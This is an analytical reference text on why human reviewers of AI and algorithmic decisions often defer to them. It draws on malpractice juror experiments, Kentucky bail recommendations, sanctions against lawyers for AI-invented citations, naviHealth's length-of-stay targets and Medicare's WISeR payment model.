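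Checking need not decline gradually. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI and either check the result or not. The best choice is usually all or nothing, so a tiny difference in skill can separate a worker who does everything by hand from one who hands everything over unchecked. The worker's choice can be sensible and still bad for the institution, which loses more from a failure than the worker does. Because the change can be sudden, an employer who waits for signs of slipping standards may see none until checking has stopped.

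A rationally inattentive reviewer should look harder when the stakes are higher or errors are more frequent, while a biased one may keep missing errors. The experiments suggest a mixture of the two. In Agarwal's experiment, people saved time mainly where the AI was confident, which suggests they used their effort sensibly, but they also misjudged how good their own information was. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the bonus and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. People might have accepted the remaining wrong answers because they were biased, because the puzzles were too hard for them, or because the bonus was too small.

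How an employer should respond to light checking depends on whether reviewers trust the AI too much or know that it is rarely wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act expects reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning may help those who trust the AI too much. It would do little for a claims reviewer who knows that the AI is wrong once in 1,000 claims and has 200 claims to review today. If that reviewer had believed the error rate was 1 in 100, accurate training would give them a reason to check less.

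## How liability and reputation reward agreeing with the AI

A reviewer who suspects an error in an output must then decide whether to object. That decision is the factor *w* in the model *d × w × a*, and it depends partly on the consequences for the reviewer. A patient may sue a radiologist, voters may remove an elected judge, and a court may fine a lawyer. If a reviewer faces milder consequences for wrongly agreeing with the AI than for wrongly disagreeing with it, agreeing can be the safer choice even when the reviewer thinks the AI is probably wrong.

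### A threshold for overriding

The following rule is this reference's own illustration. Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI's output is wrong with probability *r*. Accepting a wrong output costs the reviewer *A*, and overriding a correct one costs *B*. Overriding also takes effort *k*, such as writing a justification. The expected cost of accepting is *rA*, and the expected cost of overriding is *(1 − r)B + k*, so the reviewer overrides only if

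**r > (B + k)/(A + B)**

With *A* = *B* = 1 and *k* = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer overrides whenever the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. If *B* rises to 5, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and a reviewer who is 80% sure the AI is wrong lets the output stand. Effort also raises the threshold. With *A* = *B* = 1, it is 0.75 when *k* = 0.5, and once *k* is as large as *A*, the reviewer never overrides, because letting a known error stand is no worse for the reviewer than correcting it.

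*A* and *B* are losses to the reviewer, which may differ greatly from the harm to other people. Suppose an AI tool clears a head scan, and a missed bleed would harm the patient 20 times as much as a needless second look. For the patient's sake, the radiologist should override the tool whenever *r* is above 1/21, or about 5%. A conscientious radiologist feels some of the patient's harm as a personal loss, which brings the radiologist's own threshold closer to this one, but lawsuits and publicity can widen the gap again.

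### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagree

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested whether *A* and *B* differ. They asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case, in which the radiologist had no AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

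| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong on 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but is wrong on 50% of the scans it flags | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, 72.9% of jurors sided against radiologists who contradicted the AI, compared with 56.3% against radiologists who had no AI. This difference measures the penalty for disagreeing, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Only 50% sided against radiologists who agreed with the AI, but comparing that figure with 72.9% can't show whether disagreement hurts the radiologist or agreement helps.

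Agreeing with the AI gave no clear protection compared with using no AI. The difference between 50% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33), and the two figures for cancer are almost the same. With only about 130 jurors in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the penalty for disagreeing with the AI disappeared in the bleed case but shrank only slightly in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

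Disclosure also helped radiologists who had agreed with the AI. When jurors were told that the AI was wrong on 1% of the scans it cleared, 34% sided against a radiologist who, like the AI, missed the bleed, compared with 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. Agreement may therefore protect people after all if jurors know the AI is rarely wrong, though the gap was much smaller for cancer. If the effect is real, a more accurate AI would make agreeing with it legally safer, as well as making careful checking less rewarding.

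### Pressure towards the cautious answer

In every version of the case, the radiologist had missed something. Reporting a bleed that isn't there is likely to cost a radiologist much less in court. Radiologists therefore have a much higher threshold for disagreeing with an AI tool when it flags a bleed than when it doesn't.

Suppose that losing a lawsuit costs a radiologist 100, a false alarm costs 10, and every missed bleed goes to a jury like the ones in the experiment. If the AI flags a scan, wrongly overriding it means a 72.9% chance of losing, so *B* is 72.9, *A* is 10, and the threshold is 0.88. If the AI clears the scan, wrongly accepting that result means a 50% chance of losing, so *A* is 50, *B* is 10, and the threshold is 0.17. This radiologist would follow a flag unless almost certain that it was false, but would overrule an all-clear on a modest suspicion.

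Most of this pressure comes from the consequences of missing something, which make radiologists cautious even without AI. The penalty for contradicting the AI adds a little more. If jurors judged a missed bleed that the AI had flagged no more harshly than one missed without AI, *B* would be 56.3 and the threshold for a flag would still be 0.85.

Grayson Baird of Brown University, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with the AI because a wrong disagreement will count against them, and that patients then go through extra scans and tests, which cause worry and expense.

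*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the Society of Breast Imaging in which more than 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The paper also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably discover years later that the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

It is less certain whether this makes them follow the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Radiologists who have seen many false alarms will start with a high *r* for each flag, and some of these values will exceed even a high threshold.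 But the survey asked about trust, and a radiologist who distrusts a flag might still recommend a follow-up scan to be safe.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues next tested whether a radiologist can reduce the penalty by working differently. Their second study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, all 282 participants read about a stroke patient whose scan the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist found no bleed, and the patient was given a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times.

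When the radiologist read the images once, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read them twice (p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the lower figure is close to the result for radiologists who used no AI. That result comes from a separate experiment, because the second experiment had no group without AI, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that reading twice removes the penalty. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

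The radiologist in the story was just as wrong after two readings as after one, so the jurors must have responded to how the radiologist worked. A hospital could adopt double reading for legal protection without catching any more bleeds. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, doctors who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer were no better at rejecting its errors. Double reading might still help supervision because it lowers *B*, which makes it less risky for radiologists to stand by a correct first reading. It also takes time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against the reduced legal risk.

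Participants in both studies read a short written case on their own, with no opposing experts and no jury deliberation. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can matter even in cases that no jury hears.

### Earlier experiments on treatment advice

Legal scholars used to worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departed from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with 2,000 US adults. In its scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.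 *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023.

| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

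Both papers compare physicians who accepted the AI's advice with those who rejected it, and conclude that accepting standard advice looks more reasonable. But a physician who rejects a standard dose also gives an unusual one, so the comparison combines the effect of rejecting the AI's advice with the effect of departing from normal practice. Holding the dose constant separates the two. In the 2020 data, physicians were rated 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.7 points, so jurors cared more about what the AI had recommended than about what doctors normally do.

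Tobia and colleagues had predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as using it became more common. Instead, the effect was still present in the later sample but about a third as large. By 2023, the AI's support made a difference of only 0.4 points.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These physicians rated the unusual dose about 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the AI's recommendation made a difference of only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The physicians seem to think that a doctor needs an AI's support only when departing from normal practice. They came from academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than the experts courts appoint.

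Neither experiment included a physician who had no AI, so unlike Bernstein's first study, neither can distinguish a penalty for disagreeing with the AI from protection for agreeing with it.

### Kentucky's bail judges

A change to Kentucky's bail law offers evidence from real decisions. When police there arrested someone, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the person had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

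*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to compare two theories. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about the defendant, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If following a recommendation reduces the personal consequences of a mistake, judges should have become more lenient. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside. After the law changed, a judge could say that the legislature had recommended the release.

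Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14 and therefore received no recommendation. Defendants who scored 13 were already more likely to be released without money bail before the law, and the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points afterwards. That increase is large, given that only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released this way.

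The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. Some of the increase may therefore have come from judges who had ignored the levels before. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself added 4.6 to 6.2 points, raising lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30 to 40%.

A further check covered people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to know these people were low-risk, and had released 66% of them without money bail before the law. After the law, that rate still rose by about 15 percentage points.

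The legislature lowered the threshold rule's *A*, the judge's loss from following a release recommendation that turns out badly. Suppose the judge's loss is 1 for a needless detention and 5 for a release that goes wrong. The judge then demands money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 1/6, or 17%. If the judge can shift some of the blame onto the recommendation, reducing the 5 to 3, the judge tolerates a risk of up to 25%.

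The study's evidence against new information as the explanation is stronger than its evidence for fear of blame. Albright inferred the change in judges' personal risk from their decisions and did not measure it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect a policy that elected legislators had adopted. An earlier evaluation by Megan Stevenson suggests that official support mattered too. It found that Kentucky judges' use of the risk tool rose sharply and then, as administrators lost interest in it, fell just as sharply.

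Fear of blame fits other evidence. Albright suggests that it may explain why judges in Angelova's study became harsher after news of an unrelated violent crime, since they may then expect more criticism for lenient decisions. Albright also cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

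### How judges use risk scores as cover

Judges describe using risk scores for protection. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Several judges feared seeing their decisions in the news, and those in one county had a name for this, after the local newspaper. One judge admitted citing the risk score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Many hearings began with a standard statement that a validated risk assessment would guide the judge's decisions.

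The same judges ignored scores that did not suit them, saying "despite" the score and giving a brief reason. In one hearing, a defence lawyer argued for release because the client had a low score, and the judge interrupted to order detention, citing the client's high-capacity firearm. Esthappan found that judges take a political risk when they release someone against a score, because the person may offend again, but take no such risk when they are harsher than the score suggests.

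Esthappan concludes that risk scores help judges justify punishment, while in Kentucky a recommendation made judges more lenient. The two findings are compatible if judges need protection from blame when they are lenient. A judge who ignores a low score and detains someone will rarely be proved wrong, so *B* is close to zero and a small doubt is enough to override the score. Ignoring a high score and releasing someone makes *B* large. The radiologist in the earlier example was in a similar position, since contradicting a flag was far more dangerous than contradicting an all-clear.

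So reviewers will agree almost automatically with a tool that recommends the cautious option, and errors of excessive caution will tend to survive review. They will agree less often with a tool that recommends the lenient option, unless somebody with authority shares the blame, as in Kentucky. Interviews record only what judges say about their own behaviour, and Esthappan did not measure how the scores affected release rates.

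### The moral crumple zone

Whether a person takes the blame when an automated system fails seems to depend on whether anyone else is available to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who does take the blame, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Bernstein's brain-bleed case, the patient sued only the radiologist, and half of the jurors sided with the patient even though the AI had missed the bleed too. Kentucky's judges, however, could point to the legislature, and Albright argues that a judge there who follows a recommendation escapes some of the blame. Radiologists disagree about who will be responsible for errors involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving an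 AI system, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

A moral crumple zone is unfair to reviewers, but it does not by itself make them defer. If a radiologist is blamed for every harmful outcome, whether they agreed with the AI or not, *A* and *B* are both high and the threshold stays near 0.5. Heavy blame also makes effort matter less. With *k* = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.75 when *A* and *B* are both 1 to about 0.53 when both are 10. Reviewers have a reason to defer when blame is unequal. They also gain nothing from objecting if they can't change the outcome, however much blame they face. A later section considers making providers or deployers liable instead, which would change these incentives.

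### Sanctions for invented citations

Lawyers face the opposite incentive, because courts punish them for trusting AI too much. Chatbots sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, and a lawyer who files such a citation breaks professional rules. Here *A* includes fines, suspension and public embarrassment. *B* is tiny, because leaving out a genuine case that the lawyer failed to find rarely does much damage, and *k* is the few minutes it takes to look the case up. A lawyer who follows the threshold rule should drop a citation at the slightest doubt.

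The number of known cases has nevertheless grown quickly. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court matters involving such errors. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) counted 2,203 by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. For the United States, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

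Sanctions have not stopped people from citing invented cases in court, but these numbers do not show whether sanctions have reduced the error rate. The rate among lawyers could be falling while the total rises, because many more people now write court documents with AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting invented cases. Legal Reader cites an analysis in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The database relies on contributions from the public, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors.

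*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that some judges turned to heavier sanctions after finding that lighter ones had not deterred the conduct, and describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. Similar errors have led to anything from a warning to suspension. US courts have imposed more than $1.15 million in recorded fines and other payments, an average of around $1,000 across the 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

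That penalty may be too small to persuade a lawyer to check citations if the lawyer believes invented cases are rare. Suppose a lawyer thinks that 1% of the citations are false and expects a $1,000 fine for each false one. Checking a citation saves an average of $10 in fines, but it costs $25 if it takes five minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A $10,000 fine would make checking worthwhile, but only for lawyers who know the risk exists. The example leaves out damage to reputation, which may matter more than the fine.

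Severe penalties don't deter everyone either. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in New York found that 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer's written explanation to the court contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. He had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, who had not written any of the briefs, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports that she found neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded him.

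In another case, a reviewer did catch the errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft and objected. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

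Sanctions also have to reach the people who are supposed to review the work. In December 2025 an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over invented citations and quotations. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the partner had used ChatGPT and knew that colleagues would review her text. The colleagues did review it, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review, so each person could assume that somebody else had checked them. The firm's policy required whoever used AI to review its output meticulously, and several of its lawyers, including the partner, had published articles about the danger of not doing so.

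In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. Sparing someone who had no time to check may be fair, but it also gives local counsel less reason to refuse a brief that arrives too late to read.

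## How employers' targets and workloads discourage disagreement

Employers influence reviewers every working day by setting their caseloads, their performance targets and how much explanation a disagreement requires, whereas courts and jurors judge reviewers after something has gone wrong. An employer can keep a reviewer in place and never forbid an override, yet make overrides so burdensome that few happen.

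Workload alone can do this. Suppose a claims reviewer has 480 minutes a day and needs 5 minutes to accept an output. An override takes 20, because the reviewer has to write a justification and call the patient's doctor. The most overrides the reviewer can fit in is

**(T − Nt)/s**

where *T* is the working time, *N* the number of cases, *t* the time it takes to accept an output and *s* the extra time an override takes. With 60 cases a day, the limit is 12. With 80 cases it is 5, and with 96 it is zero. If the AI is wrong in a tenth of 80 cases, the reviewer can correct only 5 of the 8 errors, even after noticing all of them. Skimming the other cases would free some time, but the reviewer would then notice fewer errors.

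A target for agreeing with the AI discourages disagreement more directly. In the previous section's threshold rule, *(B + k)/(A + B)*, a penalty for departing from the AI adds to *k*, the reviewer's loss from overriding, because it applies even when the override is right. If the reviewer loses 10 (*A*) by wrongly accepting an output and 2 (*B*) by wrongly overriding one, then without a penalty the reviewer overrides when the chance that the output is wrong reaches 17%. A penalty of 6 raises that threshold to 67%, and a penalty of 10 stops overrides altogether.

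### The 1% target at naviHealth

The best-documented example of such a target comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run, publicly funded alternative to traditional Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65. In 2020 UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital, for UnitedHealth and other insurers. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients to predict how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. It is an older statistical tool, not generative AI, and UnitedHealth has used it since 2019.

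A case manager collects the records, runs the algorithm and decides whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. A physician then makes the final decision. Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their reporting for the health news outlet STAT, describe internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the target was less than 1%.

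NaviHealth calculated the figure over a group of patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm gave one of them 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, the manager would have a margin of about four and a half days for the whole caseload. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed it, unless other patients had shorter stays than predicted. The target may have tightened by less than the difference between the two percentages, because the 2023 target counted patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document did not mention them.

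Whether an individual case manager met the target would depend largely on luck. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, but stays vary around the predicted 17 days with a standard deviation of 8 days. The average stay for a manager's 100 patients would then exceed the prediction by more than 1% about 42% of the time, by chance. Across 100,000 patients, an overshoot that large would almost never happen. The target is also one-sided, since a manager whose patients leave early has nothing to explain.

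Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. They said supervisors asked why patients had not left on time and whether staff who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining. NaviHealth dismissed one case manager, Amber Lynch, in 2023. She said this was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account does not establish that she was dismissed for disagreeing with the algorithm.

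Workload added to the pressure. The manager with 27 patients had a caseload of 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process them all correctly. When staff complained in 2021 that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations for continued care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of this complaint and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

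### What UnitedHealth disputes

UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson did not deny that the 1% target existed, but said that it relied on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

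The target could still suppress disagreement even if much of this is true. Even if a physician decides every case on Medicare's criteria, the case manager decides which patients to argue for and writes the recommendation. If the manager stops asking for extensions, the physician has less to disagree about. In 2023, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. That rule, like the state laws on insurance denials described earlier, governs the basis of the decision. An employer could comply with it and still grade staff on how closely they follow the prediction.

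UnitedHealth also has a financial interest in short stays. Ross and Herman estimate that it saves several hundred million dollars a year by limiting time in nursing homes. Several former staff found the algorithm useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to its forecasts being treated as deadlines.

### The lawsuit

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of medical professionals and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from it. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for both the target and the discipline, so it is not independent evidence of either.

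In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on insurance claims, and the plaintiffs have to show that it broke this promise. The case may depend on what a physician must do, beyond approving a decision, to have made it.

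On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records that bear directly on how employers discourage disagreement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. It also covers policies since January 2017, documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and the work of its internal AI review board. The judge refused to order the release of the source code or the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

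The judge ruled only on what the plaintiffs may see, not on the merits of the case. UnitedHealth argued that the requests wrongly assumed it uses nH Predict to decide coverage, and the judge left that dispute for later. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, repeated the denial to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*), saying that qualified physicians determine medical necessity, "not AI".

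UnitedHealth missed the first deadline because of the volume of records, and the court gave it until 29 April (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). On 1 September the court allowed the company to amend its answer and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The parties were still preparing to argue whether the case could proceed as a class action, and no court had decided whether nH Predict determined coverage or whether naviHealth punished staff for disagreeing with the algorithm.

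### What overturned denials show

The complaint's best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which is weak evidence about the denials nobody contested and does not measure how often the algorithm's predictions are wrong. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage.

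*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The 19 insurers reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

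If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the denials were wrong (0.18 × 0.95). If every unchallenged denial was wrong too, the figure would be 99%. The true share is probably not at either end of that range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals may reflect new documents that the first reviewer never saw.

NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. These figures concern admissions, not length of stay, and the inspectors' summary does not attribute the denials to nH Predict or to staff targets. The reversals do show that reviewers acting for an insurer will readily overturn a colleague's decision when a patient appeals.

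### Records from Cigna, Poland and Spain

A reviewer's speed is sometimes enough to show whether a review took place. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used PxDx, a simple system that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the procedure, and signed the resulting denials in batches. The average does not show how long a doctor spent on any one claim, but at that rate 300,000 claims took about 100 hours, which is too little time to read all the patients' files.

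Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that patients suing Cigna asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. Cigna denies wrongdoing, according to Healthcare Dive.

Override rates are harder to interpret. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that employment clerks in Poland changed the category the national algorithm gave a job seeker in about 0.6% of cases. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The first two reasons come from the employer, and they fit the EDPS's account of offices where managers discouraged or banned overrides. The third would have kept overrides rare even without those pressures.

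Police in Spain use a national system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left the automatic rating unchanged in 95% of cases, although they could raise it if they thought a woman was in more danger. The Spanish override rate is about eight times the Polish one, but the two systems may have been wrong at very different rates, so the override rates alone do not show which officials were more careful. Both systems relied on questionnaires and fixed scoring, so they are also a poor guide to how people treat the output of a modern language model.

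### Medicare's WISeR model

A newer programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, gives the companies that employ the reviewers a direct stake in the result. CMS launched it in six states on 1 January 2026. Six technology companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or wait for a review before Medicare pays them.

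CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how CMS pays the companies. For each qualifying denial, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in that region, subtracts a discount for denials that would have happened anyway, and pays the company 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality. If the treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is zero, the company earns $250 for a qualifying denial and nothing for an approval.

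CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every denial. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and the company loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions. These rules make a denial unprofitable if the doctor contests it and wins, but not if the doctor gives up. If doctors contested denials as rarely, and won as often, as the inspectors found in Medicare Advantage, companies would keep their payment for about 83% of denials. The real share may be lower because resubmitting a request is easier than filing a formal appeal.

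The quality adjustment is weak by comparison. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, reports that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. In the example above, a company with poor scores would still earn at least $225. The scores reward speed as well as accuracy, and CMS expects a decision within three days. Lateness is easier to detect than carelessness, which may come to light only in an audit or an appeal. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that in June 2026 CMS ordered one of the companies, Virtix, to submit an improvement plan because its reviews took too long.

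This evidence does not prove that the clinicians feel pressure to deny care, because the payments go to their employers and the effect on a clinician depends on how each company sets pay and caseloads. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI anyway.

The early results are consistent with pressure to deny requests, but there are other possible explanations. EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. But the launch was chaotic. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and another company, Innovaccer, told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

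In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to an EFF court filing that Healthcare Dive describes. If the 62% is what the AI approved before any clinician saw the requests, then clinicians approved 22 of the other 38 in every 100. They would have overridden 58% of the AI's proposed denials, which suggests vigorous supervision. But if the 62% refers to decisions the company had already issued, a clinician should already have confirmed each denial under CMS's rules. More than half of those denials were then overturned on a second review, which suggests very poor supervision.

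Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter published in October 2026. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5% relative to the trend elsewhere, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the AI or its reviewers from the effect of having to ask permission, which can deter doctors even when the reviewer is careful.

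These figures show how many requests the companies deny and how long patients wait, but not how long clinicians spend on each case or how often they reject the AI's recommendation. Judging the supervision requires both of those missing numbers.

### What a low override rate can mean

Even a reliable override rate would not answer the main question. The table shows three hypothetical offices that each review 1,000 AI outputs. For simplicity, their reviewers never override a correct output.

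| | Accurate AI | Pressure | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers notice | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Errors that take effect | 1 | 91 | 91 |

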